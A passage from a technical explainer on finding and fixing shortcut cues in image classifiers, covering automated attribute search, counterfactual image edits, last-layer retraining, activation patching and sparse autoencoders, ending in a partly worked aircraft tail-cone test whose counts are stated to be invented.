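1. Propose an attribute. The agent receives a classifier's score for one kind of object, such as a vase, and can look up the real photographs with the highest scores. It lists attributes that might raise the score, such as flowers in the vase.
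2. Generate and score images. It has an image generator draw vases with and without flowers, or edits existing pictures, and records the scores.
3. Revise the list and repeat until one description fits the results.
4. Test the description on new images. A separate language model writes ten prompts for pictures of the object with the attribute and ten for pictures without it. The generator draws them and the classifier scores them.
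5. If the average scores of the two sets are too close, study the exceptions and start again. For one teddy bear detector, the agent replaced "educational settings" with direct interaction with a child.

The agent stops after at most ten rounds, but usually needs only two to four.

To evaluate it, the team built a benchmark of 130 artificial classifiers that together rely on 18 kinds of attributes, including colours, materials, settings and the age or sex of a person in the picture. Each classifier combines two existing networks. One detects the object and supplies the score, and the other checks for the attribute. If the attribute is missing, the classifier lowers the score. The team therefore knew which attribute each classifier relied on.

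They compared the agent with three alternatives. The first described the highest-scoring photographs without doing any experiments. The second did experiments but never tested its conclusion on new images. The third ran ten agents of the second kind and kept the best description. The self-testing agent's descriptions predicted the scores of newly generated pictures better than all three alternatives did, and they generally improved from round to round. The advantage was smaller when GPT-4 judged which description was closer to the truth. For classifiers that relied strongly on a feature, GPT-4 chose the self-testing agent's description in 59% to 62% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference.

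The agent had serious trouble with redundant cues. Li and colleagues built five classifiers that required two attributes at once, such as a bench that is both wooden and on a beach, and the agent found both attributes in four of them. In another five, either attribute was enough, and the agent found both in only one. For example, it concluded that the detector of benches that are wooden or on a beach responded to traditional park benches in natural settings. The agent may stop searching once one attribute explains the scores, so it could miss a tail cone that is redundant with the engine casings.

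The agent also reported that YOLOv8, which detects objects in street scenes, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. On real photographs, the average pedestrian score was 0.49 with a crosswalk and 0.07 without one. But the photographs were not matched pairs, so pedestrians away from crosswalks may also have been smaller or partly hidden. Some of the agent's other findings were much weaker on real photographs. For example, one attribute raised CLIP's score for wine glasses from 0.21 to 0.27 in generated pictures, but only from 0.20 to 0.21 in real ones.

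### Rail tracks and freight cars

A guided search can find cues without anyone first describing them in words, but it often changes several things at once. If most blond people in the training photographs are women wearing makeup, the most direct edit that changes a "blond" classifier's answer may alter hair, makeup and sex together. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with DiDAE, a method that changes one component of the picture at a time.

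DiDAE uses CLIP to turn a photograph into a list of numbers, z. A public dictionary provides 6,144 directions in the space of such lists, and some correspond to something visible, such as rail tracks. Each photograph has a coefficient c for each direction v, which measures how strongly that component is present. An edit replaces c with a new value c′:

new z = z + (c′ − c) × v

The new value is the lowest or highest in a set of ordinary photographs, which keeps that one coefficient within a realistic range. A diffusion model then generates an image from the new z and a noise code saved from the original. The noise code is meant to preserve the pose and layout.

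To find the directions that matter to a classifier, DiDAE ranks them in four steps:

1. Approximate the classifier's score with a weighted sum over the directions, using a penalty that sets most weights to zero. The directions with non-zero weights are the candidates.
2. For each photograph and candidate, work out whether the edit would flip the approximate answer. If the approximate score is 3 and changes by 0.5 per unit, the coefficient has to move by 6. If it can move by only 4 within its range, skip the edit.
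3. Draw the remaining pictures and run the real classifier on them.
4. Count a flip as verified if the real answer changes and CLIP's reading of the new picture confirms that the coefficient moved in the intended direction.

The classifier determines which components to change and in which direction. DiDAE takes every edit to the end of the observed range instead of searching for the smallest change.

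The team applied this to a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars, built on DINOv3 and trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The top direction, labelled "bin", changes the body of the car, so they counted it as legitimate evidence. Rail tracks came next, with 40 verified flips, and nobody had reported them before. Graffiti was third, and an earlier audit had already linked it to freight cars.

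The name "tracks" is misleading because the edits showed that this direction represents a central view down a receding track. The edits often redrew the whole scene and left no car in it. The classifier labelled such an empty track a freight car, but it had only two classes available. These flips show that the scene can determine the label, but not that adding rails beside an unchanged passenger car would change the label. On real photographs with tracks, the classifier misidentified only 1 of 28 freight cars and 1 of 17 passenger cars, so the shortcut rarely caused an error there.

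A planted shortcut is a better check of the ranking. In a classifier for fireboats and lifeboats, the team selected training photographs so that a jet of water predicted the label, and DiDAE ranked the water jet first. The approximation predicted 444 flips for it, of which 109 changed the real classifier's answer and 92 passed verification. A direction oddly labeled "hertfordshire" had 309 predicted flips but only 4 verified ones. It would have ranked second without the generated images, so predicted flips need to be tested on the real classifier.

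### Using counterexamples as training data

A generated picture that changes the classifier's answer but not the true class is a counterexample to what the classifier has learned. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) use such pictures to repair the classifier in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*. After a guided search, a teacher decides whether the edit changed the feature that defines the class. If it did not, they add the picture to the training data with its original label and retrain the classifier. The teacher can be a person, but in most of their experiments it was a network trained on data without the planted correlation.

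One of their datasets has a natural conflict between a coarse cue and a diagnostic feature. It contains 1,507 microscope pictures of follicles, the structures in an ovary that hold egg cells. The layers of cells around the egg determine whether a follicle is primordial (the earliest stage) or growing. Growing follicles also tend to be larger:

| | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Primordial | 776 | 155 |
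| Growing | 117 | 459 |

A classifier that used only size would be right for 776 + 459 = 1,235 pictures, or 82%. To give rare cases equal weight, the team averaged the accuracy over the four groups in the table. Size alone scores 50% on this average. The original classifier scored 65.9%, and retraining it with counterexamples raised this to 83.9%. The best of five other remedies reached 79.8%. In the examples shown, guided searches changed the follicle's size before retraining and its cell layers afterwards.

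How well the remedy works depends heavily on the generator. On pictures of tumour tissue in which the hospital predicted the label, retraining with the team's preferred generator raised the average from 55.3% to 78.7%, but using FastDiME lowered it to 50.8%. The teacher matters too, since accuracy on one dataset fell to chance when a random teacher decided which pictures to keep. The team concludes that the benefit comes from the teacher's knowledge and not just from having more pictures. But random decisions also put wrong labels into the training data, so this control mainly shows that wrong labels are harmful. Giving every generated picture its original label, without a teacher, would be a more informative comparison.

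Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared this remedy with four others on small datasets with very strong correlations and found it the most consistently effective. However, both had also worked on the original method, so this is not an independent confirmation. They also report that choosing the best model or training settings is unreliable for every remedy, because the validation data contain so few pictures in which the shortcut fails.

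Named edits can also serve as training data. When Xing and colleagues added X-rays with the view switched to their most biased training set, the share of effusion predictions that changed with the view fell from 59.3% to 11.5%. Because the same generator made the added training images and the test edits, the classifier may partly have learned to ignore that generator's traces. Testing it on real X-rays that break the training set's link between view and effusion would settle this.

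### Animals with an extra leg

Vision-language models answer written questions about pictures, so a tester can ask them directly about an altered part. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Vo, Nguyen and colleagues showed these models pictures of familiar things with one part changed, such as an animal with an extra leg or a sports logo with an extra stripe, and asked them to count the legs, stripes or other parts. Across seven kinds of picture, the models were right about 17% of the time on average. This figure does not describe current models, which have replaced the ones tested.

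Counting errors of this kind differ from classification errors. A model that calls a five-legged dog a dog is right, and its mistake is to say that the dog has four legs. It may infer the number of legs from the kind of animal, much as the tail scores came from a bird's head. It may also be bad at counting, and testing it on pictures of unfamiliar objects with the same number of parts would help to check this. Neither a wrong count nor a correct one shows whether the model uses legs to recognise dogs.

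An image pair can test classification only if the altered part is diagnostic, meaning that it helps distinguish the classes. For example, a tester could show a vision-language model two pictures of an aircraft that differ only in the tail cone, and ask which variant each one shows. Asking separately about the cone's shape would help explain a failure. If the model describes the cone correctly in both pictures but names the same variant each time, it can detect the feature but either does not use it to classify the aircraft or has not learned which variant each shape indicates.

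### When the generator changes correlated features

Image generators learn from photographs in which some features occur together, so when they change one feature, they tend to change the others too. Li and colleagues noticed that their generator almost always drew a man when the prompt asked for a person wearing a tie. A test that used such images to check whether a classifier relies on ties could instead measure its response to men.

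The toy aircraft classifier that uses only the engine casings shows how this can produce a false result. It gives a DC-9-30, with its pointed cone and slim casings, a score of −4. Suppose a tester asks for a flat cone, but the generator, having learned from photographs of MD-87s, also fattens the casings. The score rises to +4 and the classifier's answer changes to MD-87. The tester would conclude that the classifier relies on the cone, although the cone has no effect on its score.

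Several checks can detect this problem:

- Compare the regions that should not have changed. Subtracting one picture from the other shows where they differ, and restoring the original pixels outside the tail should leave the classifier's answer as it was after the edit. This would expose the fattened casings. It cannot detect an unwanted change within the tail itself, such as different paint, and it does not work for features that affect the whole picture.

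- Ask people to label the pictures. They should not know which pictures are edited or what the classifier answered. They can record the shape of the cone, the class, whether the picture looks real and whether anything else changed. Separate classifiers are cheaper, but they may have learned the same shortcut as the one under test. Human checks are still rare in this work. For the freight cars, the first author alone decided which directions were spurious, and Bender and colleagues list a blinded study with human judges as future work.

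- Make an edit that should have no effect. Asking for a flat cone on an aircraft that already has one should return the same picture and the same answer. Xing and colleagues found a fault this way. When they adapted a generator to X-rays from a new source without retraining the part that encodes and redraws the image, it distorted the area around the lungs even if they requested no change. On a scale where 0 means identical pictures, the average difference was 0.092, and retraining that part reduced it to 0.015.

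- Reverse the edit. Changing the cone and then changing it back should restore the original photograph. If the casings stay fat, the first edit changed more than the cone.

An edit that should have no effect, such as redrawing the same cone, gives a baseline flip rate, much like the same-class control for swapped parts. If 8% of answers flip after that edit and 30% flip when the generator changes the cone's shape, at most 22 percentage points are plausibly due to the new shape. The shape's effect may be even smaller, because redrawing a cone that is already correct usually changes fewer pixels than replacing it.

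## Interventions inside the network: encoded but unused features

Suppose a tester reshapes the tail cone in a large, clear photograph and the classifier's scores stay the same. The cone was visible, so either the network did not encode its shape, or it encoded the shape but the output did not depend on it. If the network already encodes the shape, changing how its last layers use it may be enough to fix the problem. If it doesn't, the earlier layers need further training, perhaps on larger images. Image edits can't distinguish these cases, so researchers also examine the activations and change them directly.

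### Linear probes

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a feature from a weighted sum of a network's activations. Training adjusts only these weights and leaves the network unchanged. To probe for tail cone shape, a researcher would run photographs of pointed and flat cones through the network, record the activations at one layer, train the probe on some of them, and test it on the rest.

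If the probe correctly identifies 95% of the cones in new photographs, the activations contain information that correlates with cone shape, but that information may not come from the cone itself. If every flat cone in the photographs belongs to an MD-87, the probe could succeed by using fuselage length. Early MD-80s would be a better test because they can have either cone shape. Even if the information does come from the cone, the network's last layer may give it no weight.

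A network can also encode information that its training task did not require. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a small network only to tell a handwritten 0 from a 1. They then froze it and trained a new last layer to classify other pictures. Accuracy was 92.5% on the digits 7 and 9, 92.1% on coats and dresses, and 61.4% on cars and trucks, compared with 50% for guessing on each pair. General-purpose detectors of strokes and edges were apparently enough for the first two tasks.

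These figures served as a baseline for a harder test. The team stacked a 0 or 1 above one of the other pictures, so that both halves predicted the label perfectly during training. The trained network followed the upper digit and scored 0% on its worst group of pictures in which the halves disagreed. When the lower half was a 7 or 9, a probe could still tell which from the network's activations with 99% accuracy, compared with the baseline of 92%, so training had encoded something about the lower digit that the network's predictions did not reflect. For the clothes and the vehicles, the probe did about as well as the baseline, which gives no evidence that training had encoded the lower half.

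A failed probe is not conclusive either, because the network may encode the feature in a form that a weighted sum can't extract, such as an exclusive-or.

### Retraining only the last layer

Waterbirds is the usual dataset for studying this question in photographs. Sagawa and colleagues made it by pasting CUB birds onto pictures of oceans and lakes or of bamboo and broadleaf forests. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the number of training pictures in each group:

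| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that looked only at the background would be right for 4,555 of these 4,795 pictures, or 95%.

Kirichenko and colleagues call their method deep feature reweighting (DFR, the method that worked best on the planted ship hulls):

1. Take a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and train it on all the Waterbirds training pictures in the ordinary way.
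2. Discard the last layer and freeze the others. Each picture now produces a list of 2,048 activations.
3. Take equal numbers of pictures from the four groups in a separate validation set. The smallest group there has 133 pictures, so this gives 4 × 133 = 532.
4. Train a new last layer on the activations for these pictures, with a penalty that pushes many of its weights to zero. Repeat this with ten random balanced selections and average the weights.

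Accuracy on the worst group rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy, weighted by each group's size in training, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because most pictures have the expected background and the new layer relied less on it.

The gain implies that the earlier layers already encoded information about the bird, because the new last layer can only combine the activations they produce. If those activations described only the background, the last layer could not distinguish landbirds on water from waterbirds on water. Labeling 70% of each group as waterbirds, for example, would give 70% accuracy on the waterbirds and 30% on the landbirds. The two accuracies would always add up to 100%, so worst-group accuracy could not exceed 50%, far below the 92.9% reached with the new layer.

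However, Waterbirds is not a clear case of an unused feature, because two networks in a separate experiment could use the bird, although the background often outweighed it. A ResNet-50 with ordinary training scored 73.8% on its worst group, but 93.7% on plain grey backgrounds. Even a network trained without any birds on the "wrong" background went from 38.4% to 94%.

The team also found that the class score for a whole picture was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. A simplified version shows how retraining helps. Let each cue be +1 for water and −1 for land, and let a positive score mean "waterbird":

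score = bird + 2 × background

A waterbird on land scores 1 − 2 = −1, which is wrong. On a grey background, the background adds 0, so the score is 1, which is right. Retraining the last layer lowers the background's weight enough that the waterbird on land also gets a positive score.

### Where the bird features came from

Retraining the last layer shows that the activations contain a feature, but not which stage of training put it there. Kirichenko and colleagues compared three histories for the earlier layers:

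| Earlier layers trained on | Worst group, original last layer | Worst group, retrained last layer |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| ImageNet only | – | 88.7% |
| Waterbirds only | 6.9% | 53.9% |

Most of the useful information about birds thus came from ImageNet. Without ImageNet pretraining, the retrained network barely exceeded the 50% that a pure background detector could reach. The small size of Waterbirds probably explains part of this. On a much larger set of celebrity portraits, used to test recognition of blond hair, retraining worked well even without ImageNet pretraining (from 39.8% to 85.0%).

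The result for birds may not carry over to aircraft. ImageNet has dozens of bird classes but only one for all airliners, so pretraining on it does little to make a network encode the shape of a tail cone.

*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) used last-layer retraining to compare training methods. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with GroupDRO. Retraining the last layer of both networks changed these figures to 91.1% and 90.0%, so GroupDRO's advantage had come almost entirely from how its last layer weighted the features. Architecture and pretraining affected what the networks encoded more than the training method did, and a large pretrained ConvNeXt reached 97%.

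The reason retraining works so well is less clear. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-Layer Retraining* reports that worst-group accuracy can improve even when the pictures used for retraining are an unbalanced part of the training set, and one proposed explanation failed the paper's tests. The conclusion that the earlier layers encode the bird still holds, since the argument above doesn't depend on how the last layer found its weights. But these results make the size of a gain a poor measure of how much balanced pictures contribute.

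### A repaired last layer can keep the shortcut

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) reproduced the Waterbirds result (72.9% to 92.6%) and then tried the method on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions in that collection have a coloured patch stuck to the skin beside them, and none of the malignant ones do.

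After retraining, the network recognised 85.8% of malignant lesions without a patch, up from 64.4%. But its accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell from 94.3% to 77.7%, so the average of the two figures rose only from 79.3% to 81.8%. The training set had more than seven benign pictures for each malignant one, which biased the original network towards "benign". Retraining on balanced groups removed this bias, which probably explains most of the gain on malignant lesions.

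Le and colleagues also looked at which parts of a picture activated individual neurons in the last hidden layer. Some neurons responded only to the lesion. Others responded only to patches, edges or plain skin, and the new last layer gave these a weight of zero. A third kind responded to the patch if there was one and to the lesion otherwise. The new layer kept some of these neurons, because a single weight can't separate the two responses. This evidence comes from a few example pictures, and they acknowledge that their activation maps may be inaccurate.

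The retrained network may also have learned a new shortcut, using traces of pasting as a sign of malignancy. No malignant picture had a real patch, so the researchers pasted patches onto some of them for both retraining and testing. The retrained network recognised 98.6% of malignant lesions with a pasted patch, compared with 85.8% of those without one.

*Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2023) introduced AFR, the label-free method that did not lower the hull-share on real ships. AFR outperformed comparable methods on several benchmarks, but the pictures it gives more weight may be hard to classify for reasons unrelated to a shortcut.

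### Copying activations between matched images

A probe shows that a feature is present. To find out whether the output depends on it, a researcher can change the activations and let the rest of the network run. This technique is known as activation replacement or activation patching, and it requires a matched pair of images, made by one of the editing methods already described. For the tail cone it would work like this:

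1. Run the photograph with the flat cone through the network and save the activations at every layer. Do the same for the matched photograph with the pointed cone.
2. Choose a layer and find the positions that correspond to the cone. In a convolutional network these are cells of a coarse grid, and in a vision transformer they are the patches that overlap the cone.
3. Run the first photograph again. At the chosen layer, overwrite the activations at those positions with the ones saved from the second photograph, and leave the others alone.
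4. Let the remaining layers finish and record the class score.
5. Repeat from the original activations for each of the other layers.

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, applied this procedure to pairs in which the second image lacks a cue. Their measure, called withdrawability, is the share of the cue's effect that the replacement undoes:

withdrawability = (original score − score after replacement) ÷ (original score − score without the cue)

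If the original image scores 10, the image without the cue scores 6, and the replacement brings the original down to 7, withdrawability is (10 − 7) ÷ (10 − 6) = 0.75. A value near 1 means the cue still affects the score through the positions where it entered, while a value near 0 means changing those positions no longer has much effect on the score.

They also measured locality, the share of the total difference between the two runs that occurs at the cue's original positions. If the differences sum to 8 at those positions and 2 elsewhere, locality is 0.8.

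Their main datasets were Waterbirds, with the background as the cue, and UrbanCars, which shows cars with misleading backgrounds and accompanying objects. In most pairs, locality fell before withdrawability, meaning that the trace of the cue spread to other positions while replacing the original positions still worked. Later, replacement stopped working for several layers in a row, which Wang and Lu call lock-in. The last column gives the median depth at which lock-in began, where 0 is the input and 1 the output.

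| Dataset and network | Locality fell first | Lock-in occurred | Median depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 84.7% | 90.8% | 0.61 |
| Waterbirds, vision transformer | 88.5% | 93.1% | 0.57 |
| UrbanCars, ResNet-50 | 79.6% | 86.2% | 0.66 |
| UrbanCars, vision transformer | 82.9% | 89.4% | 0.62 |

Part of this pattern follows from the networks' architecture. The two input images differ only where the cue is, so locality starts at 1 and can only fall as the layers mix neighbouring positions. A vision transformer of this kind usually computes its answer from a summary token that is separate from the image patches. Replacing patches after they last exchange information with that token can't affect the answer, so withdrawability has to reach 0 eventually. The architecture doesn't determine how early this happens, and here it happens at little more than half of the network's depth.

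If a tester replaces the cone's activations only at a late layer, the information may already have moved elsewhere. The tester could then see no change and wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the cone.

Wang and Lu also built a repair that overwrites the cue's activations before lock-in. On Waterbirds it reached a worst-group accuracy of 93.8%, compared with 89.8% for DFR, but unlike DFR it was given an outline showing where the background was. They report that DFR left much more of the background's effect in place, with a residue of 0.61 compared with 0.14 for their repair. The residue is the remaining distance from the cue-free prediction as a fraction of the original distance, so an uncorrected classifier should score exactly 1. The preprint gives it 0.89, which makes the residues hard to interpret.

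### When the edit had no effect on the output

The withdrawability measure in *Inference Dynamics* can't be applied directly to a feature that the network appears to ignore. Wang and Lu kept only pairs in which removing the cue lowered the class score by a minimum amount, because without such a drop the measure's denominator is close to zero and the result is meaningless. Their percentages therefore cover only cues already shown to affect the class score and don't measure how often networks encode cues without using them.

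The matched pair is still useful in this case because a researcher can compare the network's activations on the two images. If reshaping the cone changes the activations in the early layers, but by the middle of the network the difference is no larger than after redrawing the same cone, the network has lost the shape information by that point. If a clear difference persists up to the last hidden layer and the class scores still don't change, the network encodes the change but its last layer does not use it for that photograph. A researcher can use a probe trained on other photographs to check whether the remaining difference reflects cone shape or a side effect of the edit.

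Because the cone may be redundant with other cues, the researcher should repeat the comparison on photographs that lack them.

### Activations that no image would produce

Researchers can also test a feature by setting its activations to zero or adding noise to them. This has the same weakness as covering part of a photograph with a grey patch, because later layers may receive a pattern that no image would produce. To avoid this, Wang and Lu copy activations from a matched image, so each copied value is one that the network produced from an image.

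The combination of activations can still be one that no real image produces. Let a be 1 when the activations at the cone's position indicate a flat cone, and let b be 1 when a neighbouring position indicates a pointed one. In every real image exactly one of them is 1. Suppose a later neuron computes a + b − 1, which is 0 for every real image. If the researcher takes an image with a pointed cone, where a = 0 and b = 1, and copies in a = 1 from an image with a flat cone, the neuron's value becomes 1. The class score may then change, even though this neuron plays no part in how the network classifies real aircraft.

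The risk of a mismatch grows with depth, because more of the neighbouring positions contain information from the original image. One check is to copy activations from an image in which the editor redrew the same cone, which should not change the score. Another is to copy in both directions. If the flat cone's activations raise the MD-87 score of the pointed image, the pointed cone's activations should lower the score of the flat one. Replacing the activations at all positions avoids mismatches, but it only reproduces the output for the image the activations came from.

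### Removing one learned feature

Activation replacement changes everything the network encodes at a position, including colour, texture and shape. A sparse autoencoder divides this information more finely. It is a small additional network that learns to express a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned list.

In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (NeurIPS 2025), Kim, Kim and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of three vision transformers. People examined about 6,600 of the resulting features and described what activated them. Features in early layers mostly responded to colours and lines, and those in later layers to parts and whole objects. In a blind comparison that included 16 people from outside the field, participants found these features easier to interpret than single neurons.

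The team then traced which features contributed to a class score. They estimated each feature's influence by multiplying the rate at which the score rises with the feature by how far the feature is above its median. A feature that adds 0.5 to the score per unit and is 4 units above its median has an influence of 2. They kept the most influential features in the final layer, found the features in the layer below that contributed most to those, and continued down to the first layer. In a picture of a freight car, the "freight car" feature in a late layer drew on three features from earlier layers, which the team labelled "graffiti", "container" and "wheel".

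To test whether the output depended on such features, they removed one feature, chosen from a single picture, for each of seven ImageNet classes with known shortcuts. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures hardly changed (84.9% to 84.8%), but the network became better at ranking pictures of the real object above pictures that showed only the misleading feature (AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.904). The correction by Neuhaus and colleagues, which analyses all the training pictures of a class, reached an AUC of 0.917.

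The network therefore did use these features, although most ordinary pictures contained enough other evidence. Removing "wheel" in the same way would test whether the improvement depends on choosing the misleading feature.

The autoencoder may not have learned a feature for a small diagnostic part, which is the main difficulty. The team accepted autoencoders that failed to reproduce up to 15% of the variation in a layer's activations, and the shape of a tail cone could easily fall within that remainder. The labels also depend on human judgement, so a feature labelled "forked tail" may respond to the whole swallow, as the concept scores did. A matched pair of images that differ only in the tail can test the label. If the feature changes between the two images, but removing the feature leaves the class scores unchanged, the network has encoded the tail without using that feature to classify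 the bird.

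## A worked test for a tail cone and a propeller

This worked example uses real aircraft and their real dimensions, but the classifiers and all the counts of changed labels are invented. The test measures how much one classifier relies on the tail cone to tell an MD-87 from a DC-9-30, and how much another relies on the propellers to tell apart two versions of the Dornier 328, a small airliner.

### Choosing the aircraft

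According to Airliner Spotter's *McDonnell Douglas MD Series Spotting Guide*, DC-9s have a pointed tail cone and MD-80s a flat one. As noted earlier, some MD-80s break this rule. A more detailed guide by Airliner Cafe, an enthusiasts' website, adds that airlines sometimes changed the type of cone when replacing a damaged one. One aircraft, N560AA, had a pointed cone in January 2001, a flat one that July and a pointed one again in 2003. An aircraft's variant can also change. The Delta Flight Museum records that eight of Delta's MD-88s arrived as MD-82s, and according to Airliner Cafe the first eight MD-88s had pointed cones until their conversion.

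The rule does hold for the pair in this test. According to the same guide, every DC-9 has a pointed cone and every MD-87 has a flat one. A tester should still check the cone in every photograph and drop any exceptions.

The two variants also differ in many other ways:

| | DC-9-30 | MD-87 |
|---|---|---|
| Tail cone | Pointed | Flat |
| Length | 119 ft 4 in | 130 ft 5 in |
| Wingspan | 93 ft 4 in | 107 ft 10 in |
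| Engine casings | Slimmer, no strakes (small fins) | Fatter, with a long strake reaching the intake |
| Fin | Original shape | Taller, with a kink in the leading edge |
| Strakes on the nose | No | Yes |

A DC-9-50 would be a closer match in length, at 133 ft 7 in, but the DC-9-30 is more convenient because FGVC-Aircraft already has it as a class and a later step needs two aircraft that differ in length.

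The propeller pair is a much cleaner comparison. The type certificate from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA (2023), gives the Dornier 328-100 and the 328-300 the same span (20.976 m), length (21.284 m) and wing area (40 m²). Their heights differ by 5 mm. The 328-100 has two propellers, and the 328-300 is a jet with none. A table of dimensions can't rule out other visible differences, so the tester should also compare photographs. FGVC-Aircraft has only one class for the Dornier 328, so this pair needs a separate classifier with its own training photographs.

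### Counting the pixels

The photographs in FGVC-Aircraft have one to two megapixels, far more than most classifiers receive. Suppose a photograph is 1,500 pixels wide and an MD-87 spans 1,340 of them. If the photograph is shrunk to a width of 224 pixels, the aircraft spans 200, and each pixel covers about 20 cm of it. If the pointed and flat cones differ over an area of 2 m by 0.6 m, that area takes up 10 × 3 = 30 pixels, or 0.06% of a 224 × 224 input. In a 448 × 448 input, it would take up 120 pixels.

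The Dornier is about half as long. If it also spans 200 pixels, each pixel covers 11 cm, and a propeller 3.5 m across would be about 33 pixels wide. Its blades would be only two or three pixels wide, though, and may blur in flight.

These are rough estimates. For a direct count, the tester can edit the photograph at full size, shrink both versions to the classifier's input size, subtract one from the other and count the pixels that differ noticeably. The count depends on the viewpoint, because the flat cone looks wide from one direction and thin from another.

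A nonzero count doesn't guarantee that the shape is still recognisable, so the tester should enlarge the shrunken pictures on a screen and ask three people whether each cone is pointed or flat. The tester uses a photograph in the test only if at least two of the three answer correctly.

### Training on the tail alone

The tester next checks whether a network can learn the feature at all. The tester trains a new network on small crops of the cone from DC-9-30s and MD-87s, then tests it on aircraft that were not in its training photographs. The tester should shrink the whole photograph before cropping it, because a crop from the full-size photograph would contain detail that the classifier never receives.

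A person should mark the crops, because poor crops could make a learnable feature look unlearnable. When Vedaldi and colleagues trained classifiers on single aircraft parts, the best score for recognising the type of undercarriage cover was 61.2% with regions marked by people and 37.3% with regions found by a program.

Suppose the new network classifies 94% of the crops correctly. It may have learned the shape of the cone, but it could also be using paint or a corner of the fin. The MD-80s that complicated the choice of aircraft can help test this, because some have flat cones and others have pointed ones. If the network has learned the shape, it should sort the MD-80s into two groups by cone.

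Older aircraft with a replacement cone make the best test. The factory introduced the flat cone at about the same time as a small fairing where the engine pylon meets the fuselage, so on newer aircraft the two cues occur together.

Livery is a bigger problem. In a newsgroup thread by Phil, Dorsett and Press (1993), one traveller reported flat cones on all of about 15 American Airlines MD-80s, most of Delta's and none of about eight from Northwest. A network could identify the cone type on those American and Northwest aircraft perfectly from the paint alone. This was one person's count on one trip, but it suggests using an airline that had both cones, such as Delta, or photographs of a single aircraft before and after its cone was changed.

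The tester can also use the crop network to check the edits. If the network learned the shape of the cone, its prediction should change when the tester swaps the cone. If it changes for 180 of 200 photographs, the edits contain the information a network needs, so a failed edit can't explain a weak response from the full classifier in most cases.

### Fixing the measure in advance

An experiment like this offers many possible comparisons. The tester could look at one variant, one airline or one viewpoint, and some of these would probably show a large effect by chance. The tester should therefore write down the following before running the classifier on any edited picture:

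- The hypothesis. Changing the cone to the other variant's shape changes more labels than replacing it with another cone of the same shape.
- The photographs. There are 200, half of each variant, and the classifier labels all of them correctly before editing. None comes from its training data. FGVC-Aircraft has only 33 or 34 test photographs per variant, so the tester has to collect more.
- The main measure. This is the share of labels that change after the cross-variant swap minus the share that change after the same-variant swap. A change to any other class counts. An MD-87 with a pointed cone might become an "MD-80", for example, which would still show that the cone mattered.
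- A second measure, the average change in the score difference between the two variants. It can reveal an effect too small to change the label.
- The smallest effect that matters. Here it is 10 percentage points. The right value depends on the classifier's purpose.

### Three swaps for every photograph

Each photograph gets three edited versions:

1. In the same-variant swap, the new cone comes from another aircraft of the same variant. This is the same-class control from the ship experiments.
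2. In the cross-variant swap, the new cone comes from the other variant. The outline of the tail has to change too, so the editor fills in sky where the old cone was larger.
3. In the equal-area swap, the cone stays as it was. The editor replaces an equally large piece of the aircraft elsewhere, such as the fuselage roof, with the same piece from the other variant. The piece should look alike on both variants. This shows how often any foreign material of that size changes the label.

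For the Dorniers, the editor swaps the whole engine with its casing, because nobody has built an aircraft with a propeller on the front of a jet's casing. A positive result would then show that the classifier relies on the type of engine, but not that it relies on the propeller blades in particular.

All versions of a photograph have the same livery, background and viewpoint outside the edited piece, but the donors can introduce other differences. If most MD-87 donors have white cones and most DC-9-30 donors have bare metal ones, the cross-variant swap changes the paint as well as the shape. The editor should repaint each new cone to match the aircraft that receives it, and choose donors that were both photographed from a similar angle and in similar light. Propellers also need to match the scene, with still blades on a parked aircraft and blurred blades on a flying one.

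This matching doesn't remove shortcuts that the classifier learned in training. To help test for them, the tester can check whether the result holds within the fleet of Sun-Air of Scandinavia, which has operated both the propeller and jet versions of the Dornier.

Finally, people check the edits without knowing how each picture was made, as with generated image pairs. If one version fails, the tester drops all versions of that photograph, because the analysis compares them. The tester should also compare the failure rates of the two kinds of swap. If people reject 5% of same-variant swaps and 30% of cross-variant swaps, the same-variant control is too easy, and the pictures that pass may still differ in quality.

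### Working out the difference

Suppose that 200 photographs of each pair survive these checks, with these results:

| Photographs in which the label changes | Tail cone | Propeller |
|---|---|---|
| Under both swaps | 4 | 6 |
| Only under the cross-variant swap (b) | 10 | 70 |
| Only under the same-variant swap (c) | 6 | 4 |
| Under neither | 180 | 120 |
| Total | 200 | 200 |

Swapping in a tail cone from a different variant changes 14 labels (7%), and swapping in one from the same variant changes 10 (5%), a difference of 2 points. For the engines, the cross-variant swap changes 76 labels (38%) and the same-variant swap changes 10 (5%), a difference of 33 points. The equal-area swap changes 9 labels in the cone test and 12 in the engine test, so pasting in other material of the same size has little effect in either.

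To find the uncertainty, give each photograph a value of +1 if only the cross-variant swap changes its label, −1 if only the same-variant swap does, and 0 otherwise. With n photographs, the average of these values is the difference:

difference = (b − c) ÷ n

The average of their squares is (b + c) ÷ n, because +1 and −1 both have a square of 1. The variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, and dividing it by n and taking the square root gives the standard error:

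standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

A 95% interval runs from about 1.96 standard errors below the difference to 1.96 above it. For the tail cone:

- difference = (10 − 6) ÷ 200 = 0.02
- standard error = √(16 − 16 ÷ 200) ÷ 200 = 0.020
- interval = 0.02 ± 0.039, or about −2 to 6 points

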